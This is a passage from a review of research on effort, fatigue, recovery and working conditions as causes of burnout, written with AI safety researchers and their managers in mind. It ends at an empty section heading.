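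This is a conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to vary how much effort affects results, both for people with burnout and for healthy people. Frömer and colleagues varied this with volunteers. Experiments on effort in burned-out people have instead varied the reward or measured the cost of effort.

### How people with burnout respond to effort and reward

In one Dutch experiment, 40 burnout patients did worse than 40 matched healthy people on a complex attention task. The researchers then told everyone, falsely, that they had done well, and promised money to the best performers in the next round. Only the healthy group improved, and the patients reported more aversion to making an effort. The result fits three explanations. The money may have meant less to the patients (a low R), the effort may have been harder on them (a high c), or, despite the praise, they may have doubted that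 trying harder would put them among the winners (a low k).

Other findings suggest that people with burnout find effort more demanding. A second Dutch team gave five cognitive tests to 33 burnout patients without depression, 29 people who had symptoms but had not sought help, and 30 healthy people. All three groups started out equally motivated. The patients were slower than the healthy group on one test and did about as well on the others, but they reported putting in more effort and found the tests more demanding overall. In a follow-up a year and a half later, *Getting better, but not well* (2016), the patients no longer reported greater effort or demand, although they still did slightly worse on the tests. The patients in the money experiment had also recovered a normal response to rewards two years later, after psychological treatment. Neither result shows that treatment caused the improvement,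 since some people recover with time.

Most people with burnout seem to keep trying. Another Dutch study gave 40 employees with burnout and 40 healthy people a task they could do either in an effective but demanding way or in an easier, less effective way. A third of those with burnout took the easier way, compared with 8% of the healthy group. The other two-thirds kept to the demanding method despite considerable distress. *Mental fatigue in stress-related exhaustion disorder* describes a similar mixture in patients with a related condition, who are willing to work hard on cognitive tests but respond less than usual to reward. A manager may therefore see a burned-out researcher working hard and not realize that the work is more taxing for them than for others.

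*Burnout and the Brain*, a review of brain-scan studies, reports that parts of the striatum, a region involved in weighing rewards against effort, are smaller in some groups with burnout or exhaustion. The review suggests that a shortage of the chemical messenger dopamine there makes effort feel harder. This is speculative, because the size of a brain region is not a measure of its dopamine level.

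Outside the laboratory, the clearest sign that people have changed how much effort they choose to make is a cut in their working hours. *Characterization of Nonphysician Health Care Workers' Burnout and Subsequent Changes in Work Effort* followed about 26,000 staff. Over two years, 10.5% of those with burnout reduced their hours, compared with 6.7% of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for age, job and other differences, people with burnout had 1.53 times the odds of reducing their hours. The researchers estimate that about 75 people cut their hours because of burnout, but this looks like a miscalculation. The difference of 3.8 percentage points, applied to the 6,135 workers with burnout, gives about 233 people, assuming burnout caused the difference. Working fewer hours also doesn't mean making less effort in each hour, and some people may cut back so that they can keep working well.

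A better test would be to ask burned-out people directly what reward they would accept for effort. In *Fatigue Symptoms Influence Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder*, Steward, Culbreth and colleagues (2026) offered 18 people with depression and 26 healthy people a choice between an easy mental task for a small reward and a harder one for more. Researchers could offer people with burnout the same choice and vary whether the reward depends on performance. If the only change in burnout is a greater aversion to effort, burned-out people should ask for more money to do the harder task even when success is certain.

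### When effort is part of the reward

People sometimes choose effort they could avoid, such as climbing a mountain that has a cable car or playing chess for fun. Dreisbach and Jurczyk (2021) discuss this effort paradox in *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*. One possible explanation is that effort costs differ between people. A trained climber has less work to do on the same slope, and a keen chess player minds hard thinking less.

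Dreisbach and Jurczyk had 100 students switch between an easy letter task and a harder task, spotting prime numbers. On average, the students took 192 milliseconds longer on the number task, but the gap ranged from more than 500 milliseconds to slightly below zero, so at least one student was faster on the number task. As a group, they preferred the letter task, but they chose the number task more often when the reward on offer had just risen, even though it earned them no more than the letter task.

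Another solution is that people sometimes value effort for its own sake. In the simple formula, this adds a benefit v for each unit of effort, and the best effort becomes (Rk + v)/2c. With k at 0.2, raising v from 0 to 2 doubles the best effort from 0.125 to 0.25. Even with k at zero, the person still makes some effort. Enjoying the work could therefore keep a researcher working through a long period without results, or on a project that has stopped being useful.

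In his theory of learned industriousness, the psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed that people can acquire this taste. He argued that when effort repeatedly leads to reward, it starts to feel less unpleasant or even slightly rewarding, and people become more willing to work hard at other things. Managers may not be able to bring this about, however. Conner and colleagues cite evidence that self-control, at least, is stable over time and hard to improve through training. A 2023 editorial, *Effort-based decision-making and cognitive fatigue*, still lists whether people can train willpower among the questions for the field. Matching people with work they already enjoy seems more likely to succeed than trying to teach them to enjoy effort.

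### Could any result count against the theory?

Kurzban's supporters could explain any tiredness by pointing to a hidden alternative. Value-based accounts are even more flexible, because they can also appeal to felt rewards, felt costs and the enjoyment of effort. Whether a researcher spends the evening checking references or watching television, a supporter can say that they valued what they did. Even Conner's finding about feelings and habits is easy to explain this way, by saying that people with more self-control give those attributes less weight. Berkman and colleagues accept that this flexibility makes behaviour hard to predict, and that nobody has a complete list of what people value.

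Supporters can reply that some experiments set or measure value in advance. Frömer and colleagues set both the reward and the efficacy, and the results could have contradicted the account. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2013), in *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control*, predicted that people who strongly avoid mentally demanding tasks would also have poor self-control, and Berkman and colleagues report that they did.

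Dreisbach and Jurczyk also put a price on effort. After the switching task, they offered each student €2 for another round of the number task or €1 for a round of the letter task. Over six choices, they raised the offer for letters whenever the student chose numbers and lowered it whenever the student chose letters. If the offer for letters ended at €1.40, avoiding the harder number task was worth about 60 cents to that student. The researchers could therefore measure the cost of effort separately from the task switches they were trying to explain.

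Value-based models can also predict what kind of effort people make. According to *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment on cognitive control*, people tend to work faster when good performance earns a reward, and more slowly and carefully when mistakes bring a penalty. A model in which people maximise their rate of reward predicts this difference, but a vaguer theory that incentives simply increase effort does not.

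The reply is convincing for experiments like these, but using a mathematical model does not guarantee a correct conclusion. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* disputes the evidence for one proposed control mechanism, arguing that an ill-fitting model can make people seem to adjust their thinking when they have not.

Effort in everyday work is harder still to study, because experimenters can't set the value of a research project or tell a researcher how much their effort will matter. *It Is My Choice to Control Myself!* (Chow, Hui and Siu, 2022) instead collected 1,725 reports of self-control from 115 students over a week, including how much they valued the activity and how confident they were of keeping it up. But people may report valuing an activity more because it is going well.

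A research group could reduce that problem by asking its members earlier. Each Monday, they could rate how much they care about their project's result, how much they expect their effort to affect it (efficacy), and how exhausted they are. If the conjecture about burnout is right about efficacy, efficacy ratings should tend to fall before exhaustion rises, especially among people who keep working just as hard. If exhaustion rises first, or rises while the other two ratings hold steady, low efficacy is probably not the cause.

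## Fatigue and recovery over days and weeks

Tiring work is likely to lead to burnout only if some of its effects outlast the evening, the night and eventually the weekend. The evidence on fatigue over days and weeks comes from day-long experiments, clinic and hospital records, sleep laboratories and surveys of how people spend their free time.

### A day of hard thinking

Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account*, had 40 people do mental tasks for six and a quarter hours, with a ten-minute lunch break. A new letter appeared every 1.6 seconds. In one task, people judged either whether the letter was a vowel or whether it was a capital, depending on its colour. In the other, they said whether it matched an earlier letter. 24 people did a harder version, in which the colour changed 12 times in every 24 letters and they compared each letter with the one three back.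 The other 16 had one colour change in every 24 letters and compared each letter with the one just before it. Both groups worked for the same length of time, so the time of day can't explain a difference between them.

After every 24 letters, people also chose between €50 and a smaller sum. The €50 came with a wait, half an hour of mental work, half an hour on an exercise bike or the risk of winning nothing in a lottery. The smaller sum came with little or no wait, effort or risk. The researchers had set it so that each person would choose it about half the time at the start of the day. As the day went on, the group with the hard tasks chose the smaller sum more often, while the other group's choices did not change. The shift appeared for waiting, mental work and cycling, but not for lotteries. Hard work seems to have made people less willing to accept effort or delay, but not more cautious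 about risk.

The groups did not differ on more familiar signs of fatigue. Both stayed above 80% accuracy all day, and both felt steadily more tired at about the same rate. Wiehler and colleagues argue that people judge their own fatigue badly, as when a driver makes mistakes before noticing any tiredness. But it could also be that six hours of dull, easy work is as tiring as six hours of hard work, and that the choices measure something other than fatigue.

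The behavioural result has some support. *Neural mechanisms underlying the impact of daylong cognitive work on economic decisions*, an earlier experiment from the same group, also found that a day of hard tasks made people favour immediate rewards. The shift coincided with lower activity in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the left side of the forehead that supports deliberate control. The group later saw the same pattern in endurance athletes who had trained too hard. Laboratories with no stake in the theory still need to repeat these experiments.

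### Did glutamate build up?

Wiehler's team also looked for a physical cause. They used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which estimates the amounts of certain chemicals in a block of brain tissue, to measure glutamate, the main chemical that brain cells use to excite one another. They theorize that hard thinking makes glutamate accumulate outside the cells of the prefrontal cortex, where too much of it is harmful. In their account, people then become less willing to exert further mental control, which limits the build-up.

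By the end of the day, glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex, measured against a reference chemical, was about 10% higher in the hard-task group than in the easy-task group. The visual cortex showed no such difference. The gap came mainly from an unexpected fall in the easy-task group, and glutamate had not clearly risen in the hard-task group. The researchers suggest that everyone started the day with high levels because lying in a scanner and learning the rules was demanding, and that only the easy-task group could then clear the excess. That is possible, but they had no scan from before the work began to check it.

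A second measurement fits the theory better. Glutamate and a related chemical, glutamine, moved more freely as the day went on, but only in the hard-task group. Molecules move more freely outside cells, so this could mean the two chemicals were leaking out of cells. People with a larger increase in this movement also shifted further towards easy rewards (a correlation of 0.43). The correlation for the amount of glutamate was weaker (0.30) and not statistically significant.

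The most damaging objection is a simple calculation by Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*. A 10% difference in glutamate is about 1 millimole per litre of brain tissue. The space outside the cells makes up only a fifth of that tissue, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration would be about 5 millimoles per litre. The normal level there is about 0.003, and a few minutes at a few hundredths of a millimole per litre kills cells. The participants were unharmed, so nearly all the extra glutamate must have been inside their cells.

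Möller thinks it more likely that brain cells changed how they process energy, or that the easy tasks became automatic and needed less and less activity. The calculation doesn't rule out a much smaller build-up outside the cells, but the scanner could not have detected one. Wiehler and colleagues call their results correlational and accept that the brain may be regulating some other substance linked to glutamate.

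Researchers in Liège have designed an independent test with a stronger scanner and 50 young adults. In *Characterization of glutamatergic changes associated with mental fatigue*, Read, Lamalle and colleagues (2025) predict that glutamate and glutamine will rise faster under a heavy mental load and fall only partly during rest. The rest period should help test whether these substances cause fatigue, because a substance that does ought to decline as people recover.

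Other experiments suggest that fatigue involves physical changes in the brain, but do not identify the substance responsible. In *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, Soutschek and Tobler (2020) briefly disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex with magnetic stimulation. People became less willing to take on mental effort but also showed less fatigue as the effort accumulated. This is good evidence that the region helps produce fatigue. However, *Neural fatigue by passive induction* reports that repeated stimulation can tire a brain network even when people receive it passively. Fatigue may therefore not be specific to deliberate control, contrary to Wiehler's theory.

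### A depleted resource or a rising cost

Wiehler's theory gives fatigue a physical cause, but it is closer to the expected value of control than to the strength model. In the earlier example, with a reward (R) of 10, control efficacy of 0.8 and an effort cost (c) of 8, the best effort was 0.5. If a day's work raises c to 10, the best effort falls to 0.4. Raising R to 12.5 restores it to 0.5, which would explain why people kept performing well on tasks that paid for correct answers while their other choices changed.

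The theory also offers a source for the cost that cost-benefit accounts attribute to effort. In *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) observe that most of these accounts assume the cost exists, and that researchers have not agreed on where it comes from. Opportunity cost alone doesn't readily explain why remembering three letters feels harder than remembering two when the best alternative in both cases is daydreaming. A cost that grows with the intensity of brain activity would easily explain the difference.

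One finding supports the view that fatigue reduces people's capacity to work. *Feeling the force* (Otto, Zijlstra and Goebel, 2018) describes an experiment by Gergelyfi and colleagues in which people solved Sudoku puzzles for two hours. Their performance got worse as they tired, but changes in motivation did not track their fatigue or performance, and offering more money did not help. The reward may have been too small, but a change in willingness alone does not easily explain the result.

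*An Integrative Model of Effortful Control*, which Baumeister co-wrote, tries to combine the two views. It proposes that the resource is the strength of connections within a brain network, which weaken with heavy use, and that people treat this weakening as a cost. The disagreement is then partly about what counts as a resource, since a limited ability to clear waste could also be one. But neither version supports the strength model's claim about brief acts of self-control. On the best current reading, long mental work has some physical after-effect that people weigh as a cost, but nobody has identified what that after-effect is.

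### Tired clinicians

Medical records suggest that similar changes occur in real jobs. In 2014 Linder and colleagues analysed 21,867 visits for respiratory infections to 204 American primary care clinicians. Antibiotics do nothing for many of these infections, but writing a prescription is often easier than explaining that to a patient. The odds of an antibiotic prescription were 1.14 times as high in the third hour of a clinic session as in the first, and 1.26 times as high in the fourth. If 42% of patients received antibiotics in the first hour, about 48% would receive them in the fourth.

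Dai and colleagues (2015) used sensors to track hand washing among 4,157 staff in 35 hospitals. Compliance with hand-washing rules fell by 8.7 percentage points between the start and end of a typical 12-hour shift, and fell further when work was more intense. Staff who had more time off between shifts complied more often when they returned, particularly after a period of long hours.

Neither study shows that mental fatigue was the cause. Patients who come late in a session may differ from those who come early, and a doctor who is running behind may prescribe to save time without being tired. Nurses may also have more urgent tasks late in a shift. The benefit of time off is harder to explain in these ways, but managers did not assign time off at random, and the benefit could reflect sleep or mood as much as mental recovery.

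Researchers can also choose after the fact which decision to treat as the easy one. In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) treat prescribing antibiotics, opioids and certain sedatives as less effortful, so they expected tired doctors to do more of it. In *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making*, a study of 20 doctors, the researchers expected tired doctors to order fewer tests. The doctors as a group showed that trend, but the differences were statistically significant for only a minority of them. Both predictions are reasonable, but if a rise in one kind of decision and a fall in another both count as signs of fatigue, almost any trend can seem to support the hypothesis.

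*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025) avoided this by registering its predictions in advance. The researchers used records from a national telephone advice service, where scheduling sent some calls to tired or rested staff almost at random. They expected tired staff to fall back on their usual judgments and to rate cases as more urgent. Neither happened, and the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect on these judgments as if it had one. This is better evidence than the antibiotic study, but it covers only one kind of decision and doesn't show whether tired people skip tedious steps such as washing their hands.

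### What a break can restore

Even when fatigue is real, some of it goes away quickly. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021) asked 36 people to make 216 choices between resting for five seconds for 1 credit and squeezing a handle for five seconds for 6 to 10 credits. In an earlier round, they accepted these offers at least 95% of the time when they had to carry out only a tenth of their choices. They turned the same offers down more and more often when they had to carry out every choice.

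The model that best fitted their choices had two kinds of fatigue:

recoverable fatigue = previous level + α × effort − δ × rest

unrecoverable fatigue = previous level + θ × effort

The parameters α, δ and θ differ between people and set how fast each kind of fatigue rises or falls. Total fatigue is the sum of the two kinds, and the higher it is, the more each unit of effort counts against the reward. Suppose each unit of work adds 1 to recoverable fatigue and 0.1 to unrecoverable fatigue, and each unit of rest removes 2 from recoverable fatigue. After ten units of work and five of rest, recoverable fatigue is back to zero, but unrecoverable fatigue has reached 1. After five such rounds, unrecoverable fatigue is 5, even though each break cleared all the recoverable fatigue.

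The label "unrecoverable" is too strong, because the experiment lasted one session and the model has no term for recovery from this kind of fatigue. A night's sleep might remove all of it. The experiment also involved physical work, squeezing a handle, but Matthews, Pisauro and colleagues extended the approach to mental arithmetic in *Computational mechanisms underlying the dynamics of physical and cognitive fatigue*. They found that exertion raised fatigue and reduced people's willingness to work in much the same way. In the mental task, mistakes also added to fatigue. If that carries over to research, a day of failed experiments could be more tiring than an equally long day of successful ones.

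Breaks between mental tasks may need to be longer than people expect. *Effort-based decision-making and cognitive fatigue* describes an experiment in which signs of fatigue lasted for 20 minutes after a demanding 32-minute task. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* cites another experiment in which brain activity took several minutes to return to its earlier pattern, and longer after a heavier load. So five minutes between two difficult meetings is probably too short for a full recovery.

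### Sleep loss over several nights

The clearest evidence that fatigue can accumulate from day to day comes from sleep research. In 2003 Van Dongen and colleagues assigned healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks. The main test measured lapses of attention by having people press a button as soon as a signal appeared. The four-hour and six-hour groups got steadily worse. By the end, the six-hour group had about as many lapses as people who had gone one night without sleep, and the four-hour group had about as many as people who had gone two nights without sleep.

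The participants did not notice how much worse they were getting. Their ratings of sleepiness rose in the first few days and then nearly levelled off, while their lapses kept increasing. So someone who says they have got used to six hours of sleep may have got used to feeling sleepy while their performance keeps getting worse. However, the groups had about a dozen people each, and some people coped much better than others.

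Catching up on sleep also takes longer than a weekend. In another 2003 experiment, Belenky and colleagues gave people three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week, followed by three nights of eight hours. After the three recovery nights, the groups that had been given seven hours or less were still slower to press a button than they had been at the start. The tests measured steady attention, which researchers need when monitoring a long training run or checking a page of references. Designing an experiment is far more complex than pressing a button, however, and an interesting problem may keep a tired researcher alert for a while.

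### Switching off from work

Psychological detachment means not thinking about work when away from it, which a free evening does not guarantee. Most respondents to Greenberg's survey found detachment difficult. Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah (2017) combined 91 samples with 38,124 employees and found that people who detached more reported less exhaustion and fatigue, better sleep and greater life satisfaction. The correlations were small to medium, by convention roughly 0.1 to 0.3, so detachment would share at most about a tenth of its variation with these outcomes.

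Detachment from work was not reliably linked to physical measures of stress, and people who detached more were slightly less creative at work. That may matter in research, where good ideas often come outside working hours. Thinking about an interesting problem is probably less tiring than worrying about a rejected paper, but both count as failing to detach.

Most of these studies compared people at a single time, so the link could arise because exhaustion makes it harder to stop thinking about work. Trials are more informative. Karabinski and colleagues (2021) pooled 34 programmes meant to improve detachment from work, such as mindfulness training and advice on separating work from home life, and found an average effect of d = 0.36. This means a randomly chosen participant would detach more than a randomly chosen non-participant about 60% of the time. People can therefore learn to detach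 somewhat better, but this figure doesn't measure how much less exhausted they become.

Longer breaks help too, but the benefit may not last. De Bloom and colleagues (2009), who had only seven studies, found that holidays improved health and well-being (d = 0.43) and that most of the gain disappeared soon after people returned to work (d = −0.38). A 2025 meta-analysis of 32 studies by Grant and colleagues found larger benefits that faded more slowly, especially when people had detached from work while away. On either estimate, one long holiday can't make up for months without free evenings.

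### Hours and output

In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), the economist John Pencavel used records of British munitions workers, mostly women, from the First World War to examine how output changed with working hours. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and people who worked 70 hours produced little more than people who worked 56. Workers also produced less when they had no Sunday off.

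The data are unusually good for this question because the workers made countable things, such as shell parts, and their hours depended largely on the demands of the war. In most modern jobs, energetic and ambitious people choose to work longer, so their high output doesn't show what long hours do to everyone else.

The 49-hour threshold would not carry over to research, because factory work was physically tiring and often dangerous. The threshold for research could be higher, since researchers can spend tired hours on easy tasks and may need a long stretch to get deep into a problem. It could also be lower, because a tired researcher's error can waste a month of work instead of just spoiling one part, as a machinist's error does.

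Output per hour can also fall in weeks much shorter than 49 hours. Collewet and Sauermann (2017) studied call-centre workers, most of them part-time, and found that 1% more working time produced about 0.9% more output. Working longer still increased their total output, but made them slightly less productive per hour. The evidence gives researchers reason to doubt the value of a 70-hour week, but doesn't identify the best number of hours. A team could learn more by recording how often it has to redo work after a long week.

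### Does poor recovery lead to burnout?

If burnout develops from fatigue that people don't fully recover from, poor recovery should come before burnout. Sonnentag, Binnewies and Mojza (2010) followed 309 human service employees for a year. Those who detached less from work at the start were more emotionally exhausted at the end, even after controlling for their initial exhaustion. But exhaustion is only one part of burnout, and it also seems to affect detachment. In a four-week study by Sonnentag and colleagues (2014), employees who were exhausted at the start later found it harder to detach.

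Söderström and colleagues (2012) came closer to measuring burnout itself. They asked 388 working people about sleep, stress and work, then recorded who was referred for treatment for clinical burnout over the next two years. Sleeping less than six hours was the strongest predictor. High demands and thinking about work during free time also predicted burnout in some analyses. Only 15 people developed burnout, too few to separate the effects of related risks, and some of them may have been sleeping badly because it had already begun.

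These studies measured recovery once and burnout a year or two later, so they did not observe fatigue building up in between. A better study would ask people each morning for several weeks how rested they felt, and record their sleep and working hours. It would follow them for at least a year, with repeated measures of all three parts of burnout. If incomplete recovery itself contributes to burnout, people who often start the day tired should be more likely to burn out later than colleagues with the same workload and initial exhaustion. Cynicism would be the most informative outcome, because repeated tired mornings could easily explain exhaustion, but it is much less obvious why they would make someone stop believing in the work.

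## How working conditions lead to burnout

Psychologists who study working conditions try to explain cynicism as well as exhaustion. In their best-known models, the causes are heavy demands with too little help, too little reward for the effort, or a poor fit between the person and the job.

### Demands and resources

Demerouti, Bakker and colleagues developed the job demands-resources model as a general explanation of burnout. Job demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as a heavy workload, time pressure or conflicting instructions. Job resources, such as control over one's work, support and feedback, help people reach their goals, cope with demands or learn. In the model, high demands lead to exhaustion, while a lack of resources leads to disengagement, which is close to cynicism.

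Suppose a researcher has to finish two evaluations at once, but has a helpful manager and can see the results being used. The model predicts that they will get tired but stay committed. It predicts that a colleague with a light workload who never hears whether anyone read their reports will have energy left but lose interest. The model also predicts that resources reduce the effect of demands on exhaustion, although *Conditional reciprocal stressor–strain effects in university students* (Reichel, Mülder and colleagues, 2024) describes the tests of this prediction as inconclusive.

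The link between demands and exhaustion has better support than the link between resources and disengagement. *A meta-analytic examination of the correlates of the three dimensions* found that exhaustion correlated more strongly with demands than with resources, as the model predicts. But resources also correlated more strongly with exhaustion than with cynicism, which the model does not predict. A 2026 survey, *Job demands, job resources, and burnout among metro site management personnel*, found that workload correlated at 0.62 with cynicism and 0.43 with exhaustion. Another survey, *Burnout and psychosocial working conditions in a multidisciplinary hospital radiology team*, found that demands accounted for about 60% of the variation in burnout and that adding resources barely improved the prediction. Each survey covered a narrow group of workers at one time, so they give reason to doubt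 that the two links are as separate as the model claims, but not to abandon the model.

### Effort and reward

The medical sociologist Johannes Siegrist put more weight on what people get back. In his effort-reward imbalance model, strain follows when people put in more than they receive in pay, esteem, promotion prospects and job security. Researchers usually measure this with a questionnaire and calculate a ratio:

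imbalance = average effort score / average reward score

Someone who scores 3.6 for effort and 2.4 for reward has an effort-reward ratio of 1.5, and anything above 1 counts as an imbalance. Under the model, recognition or a longer contract could reduce strain even if the workload stayed the same.

Siegrist also explains why people don't do less. They may have no better job to go to, or they may hope that sacrifices now will be rewarded later. Some are overcommitted, meaning they throw themselves into work and find it hard to withdraw. All three reasons could apply to a newcomer to AI safety on short contracts.

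### Six kinds of mismatch

Maslach and Leiter look at the fit between a person and a job in six areas: workload, control, reward, community, fairness and values. The worse the fit, the greater the expected risk of burnout. *A factor confirmation and convergent validity of the "areas of worklife scale"* traces workload and control to an older theory of job stress based on demands and control, and traces fairness to research on equity.

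The same job can suit one researcher and frustrate another. *Burnout and Nursing Care* observes that some people are glad to let others handle the details, while others feel they must have a say. It adds that deeply committed staff are especially disappointed when they can't finish tasks they consider essential.

*Holistic Assessment of Factors Associated with Exhaustion, the Main Symptom of Burnout* (Shoman, Rousson and colleagues, 2022) pooled 65 studies that measured working conditions first and exhaustion four months to ten years later. The results cover factors close to each of the six areas.

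| Area | Example of a mismatch in a research team | Correlation with later exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | There are more evaluations to run than hours to run them | 0.38 for workload |
| Control | A manager changes the research plan without asking | 0.17 for lack of control |
| Reward | Colleagues rely on a tool but never credit its builder | 0.35 for lack of reward |
| Community | A researcher has nobody to ask for help | 0.27 for lack of support from co-workers |
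| Fairness | Managers share out authorship by friendship | −0.35 for fairness |
| Values | A researcher doubts that the project makes AI safer | −0.27 for agreement on values |

These links are modest. Even workload shares only about 14% of its variation with later exhaustion. The correlations also don't adjust for how exhausted people were at the start, so they probably overstate what the conditions caused. Shoman's team rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for workload, co-worker support and lack of control, but very low for values. They concluded that no condition stands out as a clear target for prevention.

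Researchers have tested some of the six areas much more than others. *Burnout in nursing*, a review, counted 31 studies of workload but only nine that explicitly tested community, fairness or values. The six areas are a useful checklist for managers, but they are hard to test as a theory because almost any complaint about a job fits one of them.

### Why people withdraw effort, or don't

These models overlap with the theory of the expected value of control, in which people put in more effort when the felt reward (R) and control efficacy (k) are higher. Siegrist's rewards are part of R. Having little control over one's work could lower k, because effort achieves less when someone else can cancel the project. Without feedback, people may underestimate k because they can't see what their effort achieves. Both approaches therefore predict that people without control or feedback will put in less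 effort, which is disengagement in the burnout models and a sensible response to a poor return under the expected value of control.

Job control differs from control efficacy, however. A researcher may choose every method freely and still have no influence over whether an AI company uses the results, so more freedom would do little to increase their efficacy. Another researcher may follow strict instructions on a project where careful work clearly produces results.

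Siegrist's model also extends the conjecture that burnout develops when people keep working hard after their efficacy has fallen. A fall in reward could do the same harm, and people could keep working at the old pace because they have no other job to go to or hope for a permanent post.

Existing studies don't directly test whether people without control or feedback put in less effort. *Correlates of physician burnout across regions and specialties* reports that doctors with more autonomy were less exhausted (a correlation of −0.36), as were those who got more recognition or feedback (−0.20). But the prediction is about cynicism and effort, and someone who has cut back their effort may not be exhausted.

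### Which comes first?

Most early studies surveyed people about their jobs and their burnout at the same time. In 2011 Alarcon combined 231 samples, mostly of this kind, and found that higher demands and fewer resources went with worse scores on all three dimensions of burnout. Such surveys can't show whether bad conditions led to burnout or burned-out people came to see their conditions as bad.

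Studies that measure working conditions and burnout more than once provide better evidence of whether one leads to the other. In *A systematic review including meta-analysis of work environment and burnout symptoms*, Aronsson, Theorell and colleagues (2017) found only 25 such studies that met their standards. They rated the evidence as moderately strong that job control protects against exhaustion and that low workplace support increases it. They rated the evidence on workload, reward and job insecurity as limited. The rating for job control is consistent with the small correlation in Shoman's analysis, since researchers can be fairly confident that a small effect exists.

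In *The job demands-resources model*, Lesener, Gusy and Wolter (2018) reviewed 74 longitudinal studies, rating 29 as high quality and 18 as seriously flawed. The results supported the model's main predictions, but in the best-fitting version, working conditions affected well-being and well-being also affected later working conditions.

*Reciprocal Effects between Job Stressors and Burnout* (Guthier, Dormann and Voelkle, 2020) combined 48 studies of 26,319 people, allowing for the different time gaps between surveys. Job stressors had a small effect on later burnout, and burnout had a larger effect on later stressors. The two-way link held for exhaustion, but cynicism had no direct link with stressors in either direction. These results fit the idea that demands mainly produce exhaustion, but they don't explain what causes cynicism.

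Reichel and colleagues summarise four explanations that Guthier has proposed for the effect of burnout on stressors. People in poor health may end up in worse jobs. Others may move to easier ones, which would have the opposite effect on the result. Exhausted people may create extra work for themselves by falling behind. Or the same work may seem harder to them, as the cognitive tests did to burnout patients in the Dutch experiments. Comparing people's ratings with records of unfinished tasks would help separate the last two explanations, because a colleague could count a backlog. However, few of the 48 studies had any objective measure of stressors.

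Sorjonen, Melin and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Questionable prospective effects on burnout and exhaustion*. Studies over time usually compare people who start with the same burnout score. Suppose two people have equal scores, but one has a much heavier workload. Since workload and burnout tend to go together, that person's usual burnout is probably higher, and the first survey may have been taken when it was lower than usual. When their score returns to its usual level a year later, workload appears to have raised it.

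Sorjonen's team reanalysed 23 effects from 13 studies backwards in time, using simulated data with the same correlations as the originals. If demands increase burnout, people with higher demands should have started with lower burnout than others who ended with the same score. In almost every case, including a study of organisational demands, the supposed cause was instead associated with a higher starting score. The only possible exception was the effect of good grades on students' burnout.

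Sorjonen and colleagues accept that the backwards test has weaknesses and can give this result even when an effect is real. They did not reanalyse the large meta-analyses, but those rely on similar studies, so the direction of influence remains uncertain. The difference Guthier found could also be partly an artefact. If questionnaires measure stressors less reliably than burnout, adjusting for people's earlier stressor scores will remove less of the existing link between the two, and burnout will seem to have the larger effect.

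### Acting before the loop takes hold

If burnout and stressors do feed each other, a temporary problem can outlast its cause. Measure both in points above a person's normal level, and suppose that:

burnout next year = 0.7 × burnout now + 0.1 × stressors now

stressors next year = 0.7 × stressors now + 0.2 × burnout now

These numbers are invented, but burnout affects stressors more than stressors affect burnout, as in Guthier's results. A researcher starts with burnout at 10, perhaps after a family crisis, and stressors at 0. A year later burnout is 7 and stressors are 2. After two years burnout is 5.1 and stressors are 2.8, although nobody has given the researcher more work. After four years burnout is 3.0, but it would be 2.4 if the two had no effect on each other. So a "vicious circle" can slow recovery without spiraling out of control.

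Early support helps more because the added stressors build up while burnout is high. If support halves the researcher's burnout at the start, stressors after two years are 1.4 instead of 2.8. If the same support arrives after two years, stressors have already reached 2.8, and the researcher needs help with those too. A manager who sees a usually reliable person falling behind should therefore ask about exhaustion early, and clear some of the backlog as well as offering rest. Clearing the backlog will help less if the work only seems heavier, but asking takes little effort.

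In *Burnout can exacerbate work stress, further promoting a vicious circle* (Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, 2020), Guthier and Dormann recommend timely support and say that job control and help from colleagues can weaken the loop. The evidence that they weaken it is indirect, because the analysis used each country's average levels of job control and support. Burnout had a weaker effect on stressors in countries where workers typically have more of both. Such countries differ in many other ways, and the comparison can't show what would happen if an employer gave an exhausted person more control.

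### The job or the person?

The same person usually reports both the working conditions and the burnout, as in every study in Shoman's analysis. Someone high in neuroticism may read a neutral email as criticism, rate their manager as unsupportive and also report more exhaustion. The two answers would then correlate even if the manager treated everyone alike. This is a concern for any study of AI safety researchers, since alignment researchers scored higher than average on neuroticism in the 2024 survey.

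Surveys taken at a single time can be misleading. In *Is Job Control a Double-Edged Sword?*, each survey's answers seemed to confirm the familiar theory that high workload and low control produce exhaustion. But when the researchers followed the same people over time, workload had no significant effect on changes in exhaustion, and people with more control became more exhausted.

Perfectionism could itself cause burnout. A perfectionist may rewrite a good enough report, which adds to their workload, and then get little satisfaction from finishing it. But the evidence from studies that follow people over time is no better than it is for working conditions. Two of the studies that Sorjonen's team examined had concluded that perfectionism increases exhaustion. In the simulated data, the effect from one study was no longer clearly different from zero. The effect from the other remained but failed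 the backwards test.

Personality and working conditions can combine. For example, a perfectionist does more unnecessary rewriting in a job where nobody says what counts as finished. To separate their effects, researchers could ask half of each team about conditions and the other half about burnout, so that one person's outlook can't affect both sets of answers. They could also follow individuals through a change such as a doubled workload, because a stable trait can't by itself explain why someone's exhaustion rises afterwards. Even if personality turns out to matter more, employers can change conditions such as deadlines far more easily.

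### When AI tools add work

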